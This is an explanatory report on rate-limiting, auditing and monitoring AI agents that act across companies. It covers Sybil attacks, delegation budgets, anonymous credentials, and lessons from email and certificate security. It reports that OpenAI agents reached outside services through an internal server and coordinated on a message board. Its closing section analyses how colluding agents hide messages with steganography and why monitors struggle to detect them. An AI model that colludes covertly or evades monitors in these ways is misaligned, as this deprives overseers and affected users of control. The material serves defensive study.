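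AUDIT got a session at the next meeting, held in San Francisco from November 14 to 20. The IETF's 90-minute agenda included an overview of the architecture and three uses for it: helping end users, tracking how companies set up cloud services, and auditing audio and text. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and the rules barred presentations of draft solutions. Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on December 1, mentions the session but reports no decision to form a group.

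There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works between companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz provide sample records but no test results. In the request form's field for open-source projects implementing the work, Kühlewind answered "potentially" logging frameworks such as OpenTelemetry, with the details still to be decided. Chowdhury's prototype is fast, which suggests the cryptography needs little computing power. But the prototype covers a single website's log, so it can't show whether an auditor could fit three companies' records together.

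Deployed systems also seem to be at an early stage. In their review, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably let people do all three of these things from end to end: trace an agent's important actions to a person, confirm that the agent stayed within what that person allowed, and contest the result afterwards.

A useful trial would have several companies' agents make test bookings with known faults, such as an altered order, a dropped identifier or a record that two companies had falsified together. Auditors who hadn't been told who caused each fault would then try to work it out from the logs alone. Their success rate and how often they blamed an innocent company would be much better evidence of what the logs can show than a demonstration that the signatures are valid.

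## Can requests from outside agents be limited without blocking legitimate work?

Logs can help an airline settle a dispute after a bad booking, but it needs a rate limit to stop outside agents from flooding it with requests. The token bucket is a common way to enforce one.

The airline's software keeps a count of tokens for each sender. These tokens are unrelated to access tokens. A sender starts with B tokens, the bucket's capacity, and each request uses one. The software adds r tokens a second until the bucket is full, and it refuses or delays requests that arrive when the bucket is empty. Over t seconds, a sender can use its initial B tokens plus at most rt new ones, so at most B + rt requests pass. If B = 20 and r = 2, the limit for one minute is 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 requests.

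The bucket's capacity helps honest senders, whose requests often come in bursts. An assistant comparing fares might send 20 searches at once and then nothing for five minutes. The bucket lets all 20 through immediately, while a flat limit of two a second would spread them over about ten seconds.

### Many identities and many calls

In a Sybil attack, an attacker gets around a per-identity rule by creating many identities. An attacker with 1,200 identities, about as many as the OpenAI agents that gathered on the message board, gets 1,200 buckets and can send 1,200 × 140 = 168,000 requests in the same minute.

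*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents edit together, limits the influence of each fake identity. The paper acknowledges that this is weak protection, because a program can create thousands of agent identities at almost no cost. It recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging operators to register. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each person at most one root credential and linking every agent to a verified person, so that a service can see which agents belong together.

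Honest users can also cause a flood by accident. If an assistant calls three agents, each of those calls three more, and this continues through four levels, one request from the traveller causes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further calls. Suppose the last 81 come from one operator and reach the same airline at the same time. The bucket lets 20 through, and the other 61 wait up to half a minute for new tokens. If the agents keep retrying during that time, they add more traffic.

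Models differ widely in how much they delegate. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test on accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started helper agents in 89 percent of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 used helpers in only 12 to 13 percent of runs. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, not to better results, so operators may be able to cut some of these calls with little effect on results. But the helpers all worked on one test system, so the figures don't show how often agents call other companies' systems.

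### What should the limit apply to?

| One limit for each | What it controls well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | A session stuck in a loop | The operator can start more instances |
| Operator | The total load from one company | One heavy user can use up everyone's allowance |
| Principal | One person's use | The service has to recognize the person, who may also use several operators |
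| Task | Calls that multiply through delegation | Every company in the chain has to pass on the task's identifier, and the user can start another task |

A limit per operator is the easiest to apply, because Web Bot Auth already identifies the operator. But the same limit won't suit every operator. A cap of 100 requests a second is far more than a hobbyist needs, but if an assistant has a million users, it allows each of them only one request every three hours or so. The airline could set caps by number of users, but it would have to trust each operator's count.

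Operators could also publish the traffic they expect to send. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card for this, separate from A2A's Agent Card. The sample card gives a rate expectation of "avg=10rps;max=100rps", meaning an average of ten requests a second and a maximum of 100. A bucket with r = 10 and B = 90 would fit these figures, since it allows at most 100 requests in one second and 690 in a minute. The card can also state how a site can slow the agent down. The sample lists code 429, the web's standard reply for "too many requests".

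Both fields are optional, and the May 2026 draft leaves their format undecided. An operator could also declare any rate it liked. The declared rate may be most useful as an alarm, because traffic far above it suggests a faulty agent or a stolen key.

### Dividing one budget

The assistant can limit a whole task by dividing a fixed number of requests between itself and the agents it calls. Suppose the traveller's task is allowed 100 requests. The assistant keeps 10 and gives 30 to each of three agencies, which can divide their shares further. The requests an agent makes plus those it gives to other agents must never exceed the number it received.

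*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule limits the whole task. An agent with no helpers stays within its own budget. If all of an agent's helpers stay within theirs, the agent and its helpers together stay within the agent's budget. Repeating this step up the chain shows that the total can't exceed the original 100.

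Software bugs can still let an agent exceed its budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, an agent can give a helper part of its own budget, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. An agent with 100 units could give a helper −50 and end up with 150. The next version fixed the error.

Lost messages are a harder problem, because an assistant that never receives an agency's confirmation may spend the same money twice. In Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), each unit of the budget is a credit that only one agent can hold at a time. Zhu and Wang prove that the spending limit holds through crashes, repeated messages and actions that finish late. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents can spend only through a gateway, a server that checks each request before passing it on.

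Companies already sell agent gateways, such as Kong's, which prices every AI request and attributes it to the agent responsible, according to *Kong prices every AI request, and attributes it to the agent* (2026). A gateway on the operator's side can add up everything the operator's agents send, but only if they have no other route out, and OpenAI's agents found another route through an internal server.

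A budget for each task needs a limit per person as well, because someone could otherwise get around it by starting more tasks. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway for company data, keeps one account for a task and all its helpers, but a second task for the same person gets a separate account.

Dividing the budget can also block legitimate work. If one agency needs 45 requests and the other two need five each, the first runs out at 30 even though the three need only 55 of their 90. The agencies could return unused requests or draw from one shared counter, but with a shared counter they would have to contact its server before every request. *AESP* (2026), a payment design, sends requests that need review to the person at the top of the chain and doesn't let a parent agent approve them. This is safer, but the work stops until the person answers.

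### Limiting a person without learning who it is

A limit per person seems to require knowing who each person is. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, avoids this with single-use tokens that a website can check but can't trace to a user. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it could work for AI agents. If the booking agency wanted to allow each traveller 100 requests an hour, the process would be:

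1. The traveller signs in to the assistant's operator, which checks that the account has tokens left for this hour.
2. The assistant's software picks a long random number, disguises it, and sends the disguised version to an issuer that the agency trusts.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and signature together are one token.
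5. The software sends the token with a request. The agency checks the signature, confirms that the number is new, and adds it to a list of used numbers.

In the version based on RSA, a common signature method, the software disguises the original number m by multiplying it by rᵉ, where r is another random number and e is the issuer's public key. The issuer signs the result by raising it to the power d, its private key. This gives mᵈ × r, because raising rᵉ to the power d gives back r. The software then divides by r to get mᵈ, the signature on m. (All of this uses remainders after division by a large fixed number.) The issuer has never seen m or mᵈ, so it can't recognize the token later, even if it compares records with the agency.

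The agency still has to trust the operator to give each person only one allowance. If the operator let someone open 1,200 accounts, the agency could receive up to 120,000 valid tokens an hour without being able to tell from the tokens that they all belonged to one person. The agency also relies on the issuer to protect its private key, since anyone who stole the key could make unlimited tokens.

The traveller doesn't have to trust the issuer to forget anything, but the issuer must use the same key for everyone. If it used a different key for each user, it could recognize their tokens. Network addresses and timing can also identify a person. If the assistant runs in the operator's data center, the operator can see all of its requests.

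### Newer credentials

Privacy Pass has three main drawbacks for this purpose, according to Cloudflare. A thousand RSA tokens require about 500 kilobytes of messages, a user can't safely reuse a token at a second site, and a site that detects an attack can't cancel the tokens the attacker still holds. Two newer designs address some of these problems:

- With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the software gets one credential and derives a fixed number of untraceable uses from it. In Cloudflare's test, getting a credential for 1,000 uses took less than one kilobyte. An agent can make many requests at once, but the site still can't cancel a credential.
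- Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden balance. The site learns only that the balance is high enough, then issues a new credential with a lower balance. It can deduct more for a suspicious request, or cut the user off by not issuing a new credential. But the agent has to wait for each reply before it can use the credential again, which would slow down an assistant that searches 20 fares at once.

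In both designs, the issuer and the website must share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. ARC's future is also doubtful, because the IETF draft for issuing it, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), expired in September and the working group lists it as dead.

Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), as Constantin reported in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (2026). Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) starts from the principle that a rate limit works only if it depends on something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account. An Anchor, which is a company that can confirm the user has one of these, gives the user a few endorsements. The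 user's browser then gives an endorsement to a Moderator, which manages limits for one or more sites, in exchange for a credential with a hidden balance. The Moderator learns only that one of the Anchors it trusts has endorsed the user.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier describe the underlying protocol in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026). They calculate an abuser's total access as X × E, where X is the number of requests the abuser can make before losing a credential and E is the number of endorsements the abuser holds. For example, an abuser with four endorsements and 50 requests per credential gets 200 requests. The design therefore limits a Sybil attack only to the extent that Anchors keep endorsements scarce.

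Hiding the Anchor means the Moderator must give all newcomers the same starting allowance, which Mozilla expects to be low enough for the least reliable Anchor. An honest user's agent may therefore start with a tight limit and earn more over time. The Moderator also can't see directly which Anchor is endorsing abusers. The designers plan to find this out with encrypted reports that reveal only totals, but that section of the July draft is unfinished.

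*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same approach to automated agents. A site could use these credentials to limit each agent separately, but not to block a particular agent or audit its behavior. The draft warns that an operator can collect several credentials if registration is cheap.

Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' network addresses, according to *Moving past bots vs. humans* (Cloudflare, 2026). This is good evidence that the cryptography is practical at a large scale, but not that it can control agents. PACT was still not live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

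### Charging for requests

Fake identities don't help an attacker avoid a per-request charge. At a tenth of a cent each, 168,000 requests cost $168 whether they come from one identity or 1,200. The traveller's 120 requests would cost 12 cents. The web has a standard code, 402, for "payment required". Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase released in 2025, a site replies with this code and a price, and the agent's software pays and repeats the request.

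But $168 is unlikely to deter a competitor who wants to copy an airline's whole price list. A higher price would deter more abuse but also more comparison shopping. Payments can also identify the user, which would undo the privacy that anonymous credentials provide. Lane (2026), in *Rethinking The API Free Tier In The Agentic Age*, discusses the pressure on the free access that many online services offer to software. If services withdraw free access, small developers will lose a cheap way to build and test agents.

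Another option is to charge for each identity. Rescorla and Barnes mention a $100 payment as one condition an Anchor might set. At that price, 1,200 identities would cost an attacker $120,000. If the payment were a refundable deposit, honest operators would get their money back, but whoever held the deposits would have a reason to invent violations. A neutral party would have to decide when an operator forfeits its deposit, and it might have only the companies' own logs as evidence.

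### Limiting what requests can do

A single request can buy the wrong ticket or download a file of medical records, and a token bucket treats it the same as a fare search. The bucket described earlier would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either, because the agents averaged far fewer than two requests a second.

The airline can instead set limits according to what an action does. It might allow thousands of searches but only two unpaid seat reservations, and require the traveller's approval for every purchase. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings for a chain of agents, covering computing cost, irreversible effects, total potential damage, the sensitivity of data, the combination of different domains, and the length of the chain. The surrounding software enforces these ceilings, which can be lowered but not raised as authority passes down the chain. FactGate limits how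 much information an agent can obtain, and doesn't count a fact again when a helper requests one the task already has.

If these limits apply to each identity, an attacker can also get around them by creating many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. If 1,200 identities each reserved one seat without paying, they could fill more than six 180-seat planes. The airline could instead let all unverified agents together reserve no more than ten seats on a flight. An attacker could take all ten and shut out honest unverified agents, but people and known agents could still book the other 170.

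*AgentValve* (2026) uses a similar idea for payments. It limits how much value can flow from honest agents to a suspicious group, however many fake agents the group contains. An attacker can still use up honest agents' capacity by sending payments along a long route. On a route of five links, spending $10 can use up $10 of capacity on each of four honest links, so the design also limits route length.

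### Emergency stops

An emergency stop lets a service cut off an operator, a type of action or all outside agents. It can limit the damage from a fault that no one anticipated, and stock exchanges halt trading for a similar reason. But someone has to notice the fault first. If the airline took 30 seconds to react to the 1,200 identities, 1,200 × (20 + 2 × 30) = 96,000 requests could already have passed.

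Stopping all agents also interrupts honest ones, perhaps after they have paid for a flight but before they have booked the hotel. An attacker might trigger a stop to shut out competitors. The airline could reduce this harm by blocking new purchases while allowing searches, cancellations and checks on existing bookings.

The stop also has to reach helper agents further down the chain. FactGate checks a helper's authority and every authorization above it each time the helper acts, so canceling the original authorization would stop the helpers too. This works because all the agents use one gateway. Without a shared gateway, an airline that blocks the agency can't stop the agency's agent from trying another airline.

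### Who pays when a limit is wrong?

These limits are harder on small operators than on large ones. A $100 registration fee comes to a hundredth of a cent per user for an assistant with a million users, but a hobbyist who is the only user of an agent pays the full $100. A large company can also ask an airline to raise its request cap, while an individual developer who asks may not get a reply.

The choice of evidence can also exclude people. Cloudflare warns that requiring approved hardware would shut out people with older devices, and requiring an Apple or Google account would shut out users of less common systems. The rud.is blog post *PACT: the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that PACT could concentrate trust in a few large companies. PACT's designers want to avoid this by letting any website act as an Anchor and letting each Moderator choose which Anchors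 to accept. But Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that large Moderators have an advantage because they see more user behavior.

Limits on agent requests could most hurt people who rely on assistive agents. Someone who can't use a mouse may need an agent to fill in a booking form, and a limit that only delays other customers could leave them unable to book. An agent that reads a whole site aloud may also make more requests than a sighted person. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes giving anonymous personal agents the same free, limited access as anonymous human visitors, and blocking agents only for malicious behavior. Sites would still choose their own limits, so one could follow the proposal and still set the free allowance too low for a screen-reading agent.

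PACT would let an agent use its owner's credentials and so have the same access as the owner. The site couldn't tell from the credential whether a person or an agent had made the request, and a disabled user wouldn't have to disclose a disability to get access. But if the agent malfunctioned, the owner would lose access too, possibly at every site that uses the same Moderator.

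## What does experience with network security suggest?

Email providers, internet carriers and browser makers have handled traffic from strangers for decades. They too had to decide whom to believe, what to let through and who should pay for the checks. Their defenses have a track record, which most of the proposals for agents are too new to have.

### Email authentication did not end spam

Email's original design let a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three later additions let the receiving mail server check it, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, explain. Suppose a message claims to come from the booking agency's domain, its name on the internet:

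- Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the agency publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server checks that the message came from one of them. But SPF covers a return address that mail servers exchange in the background, which can differ from the "From" line.
- Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the agency's server signs the message. If a message has no signature, though, the receiver can't tell whether it is a forgery or the agency simply doesn't sign.
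- DMARC, short for a much longer name, connects the two. The domain in the "From" line must match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The agency also publishes what receivers should do with messages that fail: deliver them anyway, treat them as spam or reject them.

Before 2019, surveys found DMARC on fewer than 5 percent of domains. Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025 and saw the share rise from 55.6 to 58.4 percent. Only 14.8 percent ended the year with the recommended setup, which rejects every forgery and sends the owner reports. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports a similar scan from August 2026, which found DMARC on 58.1 percent of domains. Of those, 64 percent asked receivers to reject failed messages or treat them as spam. Adoption is much lower among less popular domains. DMARCguard's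 *DMARC enforcement gap* cites a crawl of 73.3 million domains that found a policy on 14.9 percent.

Owners have reason to hesitate, because a strict policy can block their own mail if they forget, for example, an outside company that sends their newsletters.

Much of the pressure to adopt DMARC came from the largest receivers. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day would have to use all three methods, and Microsoft joined them in May 2025. Gmail slows down bulk mail that fails SPF and returns an error code that identifies the problem, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 percent, as reported in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication.

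Authentication did not end spam, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate its mail correctly. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day when it announced its new rules for senders, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Mail providers therefore also track each domain's reputation, for example by how often people mark its messages as spam. Authentication makes this record more useful, since a spammer can no longer easily impersonate a sender with a good reputation.

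A travel site could treat agents the same way, requiring signatures for faster access and keeping a track record for each operator. But it would have less bargaining power than Gmail, which has so many users that bulk senders need to be able to reach them. An airline that turned away unsigned agents might lose customers to a competitor. Cloudflare is closer to Gmail's position because it handles traffic for so many sites.

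DMARC also relies on every email naming a domain in its "From" line, which tells the receiver whose policy to look up. Agent traffic often has no equivalent. An agent working through a browser may not identify its operator. The operator could publish a promise to sign every request, but the airline wouldn't know that the promise applied to this request.

### Filtering that mostly helps other people

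Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's network address, but the sending machine fills in that address and can use a false one. Attackers exploit this in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service until it stops working. In one kind, called an amplification attack, the attacker sends queries to many public servers and gives the victim's address as the source. The servers send the victim their replies, which are much larger than the queries.

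By 2000, floods of traffic with false addresses were common enough that researchers were proposing ways to trace them, but nobody deployed these methods because they cost too much and needed too much coordination, according to *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, by Luckie, Beverly and colleagues. In 2018, an attack on the software platform GitHub reached 1.35 terabits a second. *Aliens Among Us*, by Anghel, Gañán and colleagues, notes that 49 percent of the attacks Cloudflare recorded in late 2024 were of a type that can use false addresses.

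Attackers can also use a false address to frame someone. In April 2019, an attacker sent suspicious probes that appeared to come from large US banks. Security products blocked the banks, and some customers could no longer reach the banks. Someone who could forge a travel assistant's requests might get the assistant banned from airline sites in the same way, so honest operators have their own reason to sign their requests.

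A network operator knows which addresses it has assigned, so it can block false ones by dropping any outgoing packet with a different source address. Internet engineers have recommended this simple remedy since 2000 under the name BCP 38.

But an operator that does this protects other networks, not its own. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (*SAVing the Internet*, 2020) add that customers can't see whether their provider filters, so filtering doesn't improve its reputation. A handful of unfiltered networks is also enough to keep the attacks possible. The study found evidence of missing filters at 250 of 334 internet providers in 61 countries. Providers with higher revenue or prices did no better, which suggests that lack of money isn't the main obstacle.

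Reminders didn't help much either. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed a test. After the emails stopped, networks kept fixing the problem at the same rate, although public notices on operators' mailing lists continued.

Their tests in the year to August 2019 found that at least a quarter of networks let false addresses out. CAIDA, the research center that runs the tests, reports in *State of IP Spoofing* that this share had barely changed by November 2026, when 202 of 777 networks, or 26 percent, let out at least some false addresses. This count excludes tests from behind home routers and similar devices, which often block false addresses themselves.

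Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, found a much worse picture in January, with no outgoing filter on 85.8 percent of the 2,648 networks they could measure. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. CAIDA depends on volunteers, who may be rarer on badly run networks. Wang and colleagues also used a remote scan that can detect missing filters but can't confirm that filters are present. That scan doesn't work for IPv6, the newer type of internet address, and there they found consistent filters on 80.5 percent of networks. For the older type, the true share of networks without outgoing filters is likely between 26 and 86 percent, which is poor for a measure that is 26 years old.

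The incentives for containing one's own agents are similar. OpenAI would have had to spend money and time on tighter sandboxes, and much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face. Agents' requests are also harder to check than network addresses. A router only has to compare an address with a list, but no operator has a list of every harmful request its agents could make.

Agreement on security measures may be easier to reach for AI agents than for the internet. More than 60,000 separately run networks make up the internet, while a few companies supply the models behind many of the most capable agents. An agreement among those companies could cover a lot of agent traffic, though not traffic from agents built on freely downloadable models.

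Luckie and colleagues conclude that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to turn filtering on by default. For agents, this would mean software that comes with signing, request caps and restricted internet access turned on, so operators too rushed to configure it would still have these protections.

### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

Signing still requires trusting somebody. When a booking agency downloads an operator's key directory, it relies on a web certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. Browsers and other software trust hundreds of certificate authorities, and traditionally any one of them could issue a certificate for any website.

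According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an intruder broke into the web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on June 17, 2011, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, canceled the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the breach. But it had missed one for google.com. For weeks, someone used that certificate to pose as Google to roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, and could have read their messages and passwords. The public learned of it on August 28, when somebody posted the certificate online.

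Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. Software makers had to stop trusting any of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones that Dutch government services used. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that this put DigiNotar's certificate operation out of business.

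The breach helped motivate Certificate Transparency, which works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate. Major browsers reject a certificate that has too few, and most require at least two.
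4. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert website owners to new certificates in their names.

A false certificate can still work for a while, but its issuer can't easily keep it secret. However, a dishonest log operator could promise to publish a certificate and then leave it out. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) used software to prove what a formal model of the system can guarantee. The basic system reliably identifies the guilty party only if the log is honest. An extra check in Chrome can remove that condition. Volunteers' browsers send Google some of the timestamps they receive, and Google checks that the logs published the certificates as promised.

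Someone also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses. Fina said they were internal tests. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs both a log and a monitoring service, missed them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare explains in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its monitor didn't handle certificates for numerical addresses, and that it had left some alerts off because there were too many. It also calls the discovery lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that use this kind of service don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept these out of the logs.

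Agent operators could copy this system for their keys and Agent Cards. An operator knows which keys it created, so it would recognize a false one in a public log. The agency's software would also have to refuse keys that weren't logged, as browsers do with certificates.

The system wouldn't work nearly as well for the messages agents exchange. Companies can't publish their customers' travel plans, and even if they did, a stranger reading "one business-class seat to Tokyo" couldn't tell whether the traveller had asked for it.

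Agents could also avoid part of the original problem. In Agent Trust Infrastructure, each organization's authority vouches only for its own agents, so an attacker who took over one authority could impersonate only that organization.

### Why most alerts can be false

Cloudflare's customers also received too many alerts. Its monitoring service, which covers more than 650,000 domains, used to email them about every new certificate, including routine renewals that Cloudflare itself had ordered. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that one customer admitted to no longer reading the emails. Cloudflare now records a hash of the public key whenever it orders a certificate, and sends no alert if the key in a logged certificate matches.

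Filtering was easy here because Cloudflare had a list of its own certificates. A company looking for malicious agents has no such list and must rely on a detector that makes mistakes. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose agents send an airline 10 million messages, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99 percent of the malicious ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand. If M is the number of malicious messages, N the number of innocent ones, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

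share of alerts that are real = (M × d) / (M × d + N × f)

The detector catches 99 of the 100 malicious messages. It also flags 0.1 percent of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, or about 10,000. Only 99 of about 10,099 alerts are real, roughly 1 percent. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the airline's staff need almost 1,700 hours to check them all.

Catching the last malicious message would add only one true alert. Reducing the false-positive rate makes much more difference:

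| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Axelsson reached a similar result for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve that rate, and expected security staff to start ignoring the alerts.

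The airline could instead check only the riskier traffic. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million messages are purchases by operators it has never dealt with, and that these include 80 of the malicious ones. The same detector would then give about 79 true alerts and 100 false ones, so 44 percent of its alerts would be real. However, the airline wouldn't be looking for the other 20 malicious messages.

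It could also run a second detector on everything the first one flags. A second detector of the same quality would cut the 10,000 false alerts to about ten if the two made unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes are often related. For example, both might flag a security researcher's agent that quotes an attack to ask about it.

AI has changed one of Axelsson's assumptions, that a single busy person would check the alerts. Hugging Face already uses a model to sort its security records, and a model can read 10,000 alerts cheaply. Axelsson's arithmetic still applies to the model's decisions. If the airline automatically blocks what the model flags, each remaining false positive stops a customer from booking.

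All these figures also depend on how common attacks are, and nobody has measured this for traffic between organizations' agents. Spam is easier to filter because it is common. If half of the 10 million messages were malicious, 99.9 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Gmail's success with spam is therefore weak evidence that an airline could find a few dangerous agents among millions of harmless ones.

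### What encryption hides, and the cost of looking inside

A detector has to be able to read the messages. A carrier can't read encrypted traffic, but it can see addresses, times and amounts of data, and often the name of the website. Before connecting to a site, a computer usually uses the site's name to look up its network address, and in September 2025 about 60 percent of the lookups that reached Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service were unencrypted.

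These clues can be enough to notice that something is wrong. If a research sandbox that should have no internet access starts sending data to an outside storage service, its operator can raise the alarm without reading the data. But the clues won't show whether an assistant asked the agency for an economy or a business-class seat.

A company can inspect the encrypted traffic of its own computers by setting up a private certificate authority and making those computers trust it. A gateway then poses as each outside website, decrypts the messages, checks them and sends them on over a new encrypted connection.

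This is technically close to what the attacker did to Google's users in 2011, except that the computers' owner consents. The gateway handles every password, access token and private message that passes through it. Anyone who stole its signing key could impersonate any website to the company's machines. Those machines would also no longer check outside certificates themselves, so a gateway that checks them poorly could let a false one through. Inspection also interferes with credentials tied to a key at one end of the encrypted connection, because the connection now ends at the gateway.

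The company also can't extend this to its partners. An airline can't make the booking agency's computers trust the airline's certificate authority, and the agency would be unwise to do so. The airline doesn't need it to, because each company can already check the messages it sends and receives. Checking at each end avoids most of the risks of a gateway in the middle.

### Messages in ordinary language

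Most of these older defenses check something with a fixed meaning, such as whether a packet's source address is on the network's list or whether a website's owner ordered a certificate. The same methods can work for an agent's key, operator and request count, which don't depend on what the agent writes.

It is hard to tell from a message's text alone whether to block it. "Please send me the passenger list for tonight's flight" is a routine request from the company that handles the airline's baggage, but may be the start of a crime if it comes from anyone else. An attacker can also keep rewording the request.

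Axelsson describes two ways to detect intrusions, and open-ended language makes both harder. The first is to define forbidden behavior in advance. A rule that matches exact wording misses paraphrases, while a broader rule flags more innocent messages. The second is to learn what is normal and flag whatever is unusual. But an agent composes each request as it goes, so normal messages vary, and when its operator switches to a new model, all of its messages may change suddenly even though nothing is wrong.

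The airline can avoid some of this by limiting where free text has an effect. It could let agents discuss routes and baggage in ordinary language but accept a booking only as a form with separate fields for the traveller, flight, price and approval. Its software could then check the price against the authorized limit, regardless of what the agents had said. An outside agent could still trick the airline's agent into revealing information in conversation, so the airline's agent shouldn't have access to passenger lists.

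## Can hidden messages between agents be detected?

Screening an agent's messages depends on being able to tell what they mean. Two agents could defeat the screening with steganography, hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange and will stop them at the first sign of a secret. They need to hide the plan in letters that the warden takes for small talk.

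A travel assistant and a booking agency's agent might hide messages to each other from a company that inspects their traffic. The agents' operators may not know this is happening. For example, an attacker who has taken over the assistant could use hidden messages to leak a traveller's medical history. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which leading AI models hid information in natural-sounding text.

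Steganography is one kind of covert channel, which passes information in a way the monitored system's designers did not intend. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up was another, but investigators could read its posts once they found it.

### How much hidden messages differ from innocent ones

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden knows how often each possible letter occurs in innocent correspondence and looks for a different pattern. Cachin measures the difference with relative entropy:

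D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of message x among innocent messages, Q(x) is its probability among messages with hidden content, and the sum covers every possible message. If P and Q are identical, D is zero and the warden can only guess.

Suppose innocent messages are long or short equally often, while 60 percent of messages with hidden content are long. Then D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.029 bits. Cachin proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least 2^(−D) of the messages with hidden content, which here is 98 percent. If the prisoners hide something in each of n independent messages, the minimum falls to 2^(−nD), so the warden needs about 150 messages to get it below 5 percent, and prisoners with a short plan can finish long before then.

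*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this theory to agents from different organizations, none of which can look inside another's models. An airline that suspects two outside agents can examine only their messages, tool calls and timing, and often not all of these. If its detector wrongly flags a share α of innocent messages, it can catch at most α + δ of the hidden ones, where δ is the largest gap between the two patterns' probabilities for any set of messages. In the example, δ is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent catches at most 11 percent of single hidden messages. Better software can't raise this because the limit depends only on the messages.

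A monitor's advantage over guessing shrinks further when it sees fewer messages. If each message adds its own share of the evidence, a monitor that sees a quarter of the colluders' messages has half the advantage, according to Ghanem's bound. Agents with many tools also have more places to hide information, so they can put less in each.

Colluding agents may need to exchange very little information. Ghanem gives the example of a purchasing platform where competing suppliers' agents secretly agree on who will win each round. With eight suppliers, they need only three bits to name the winner. Each bid looks reasonable, and no agent breaks its own company's rules. Ghanem proposes a detector for such cases but has published only placeholder results, so nobody knows how close it would come to the theoretical limit.

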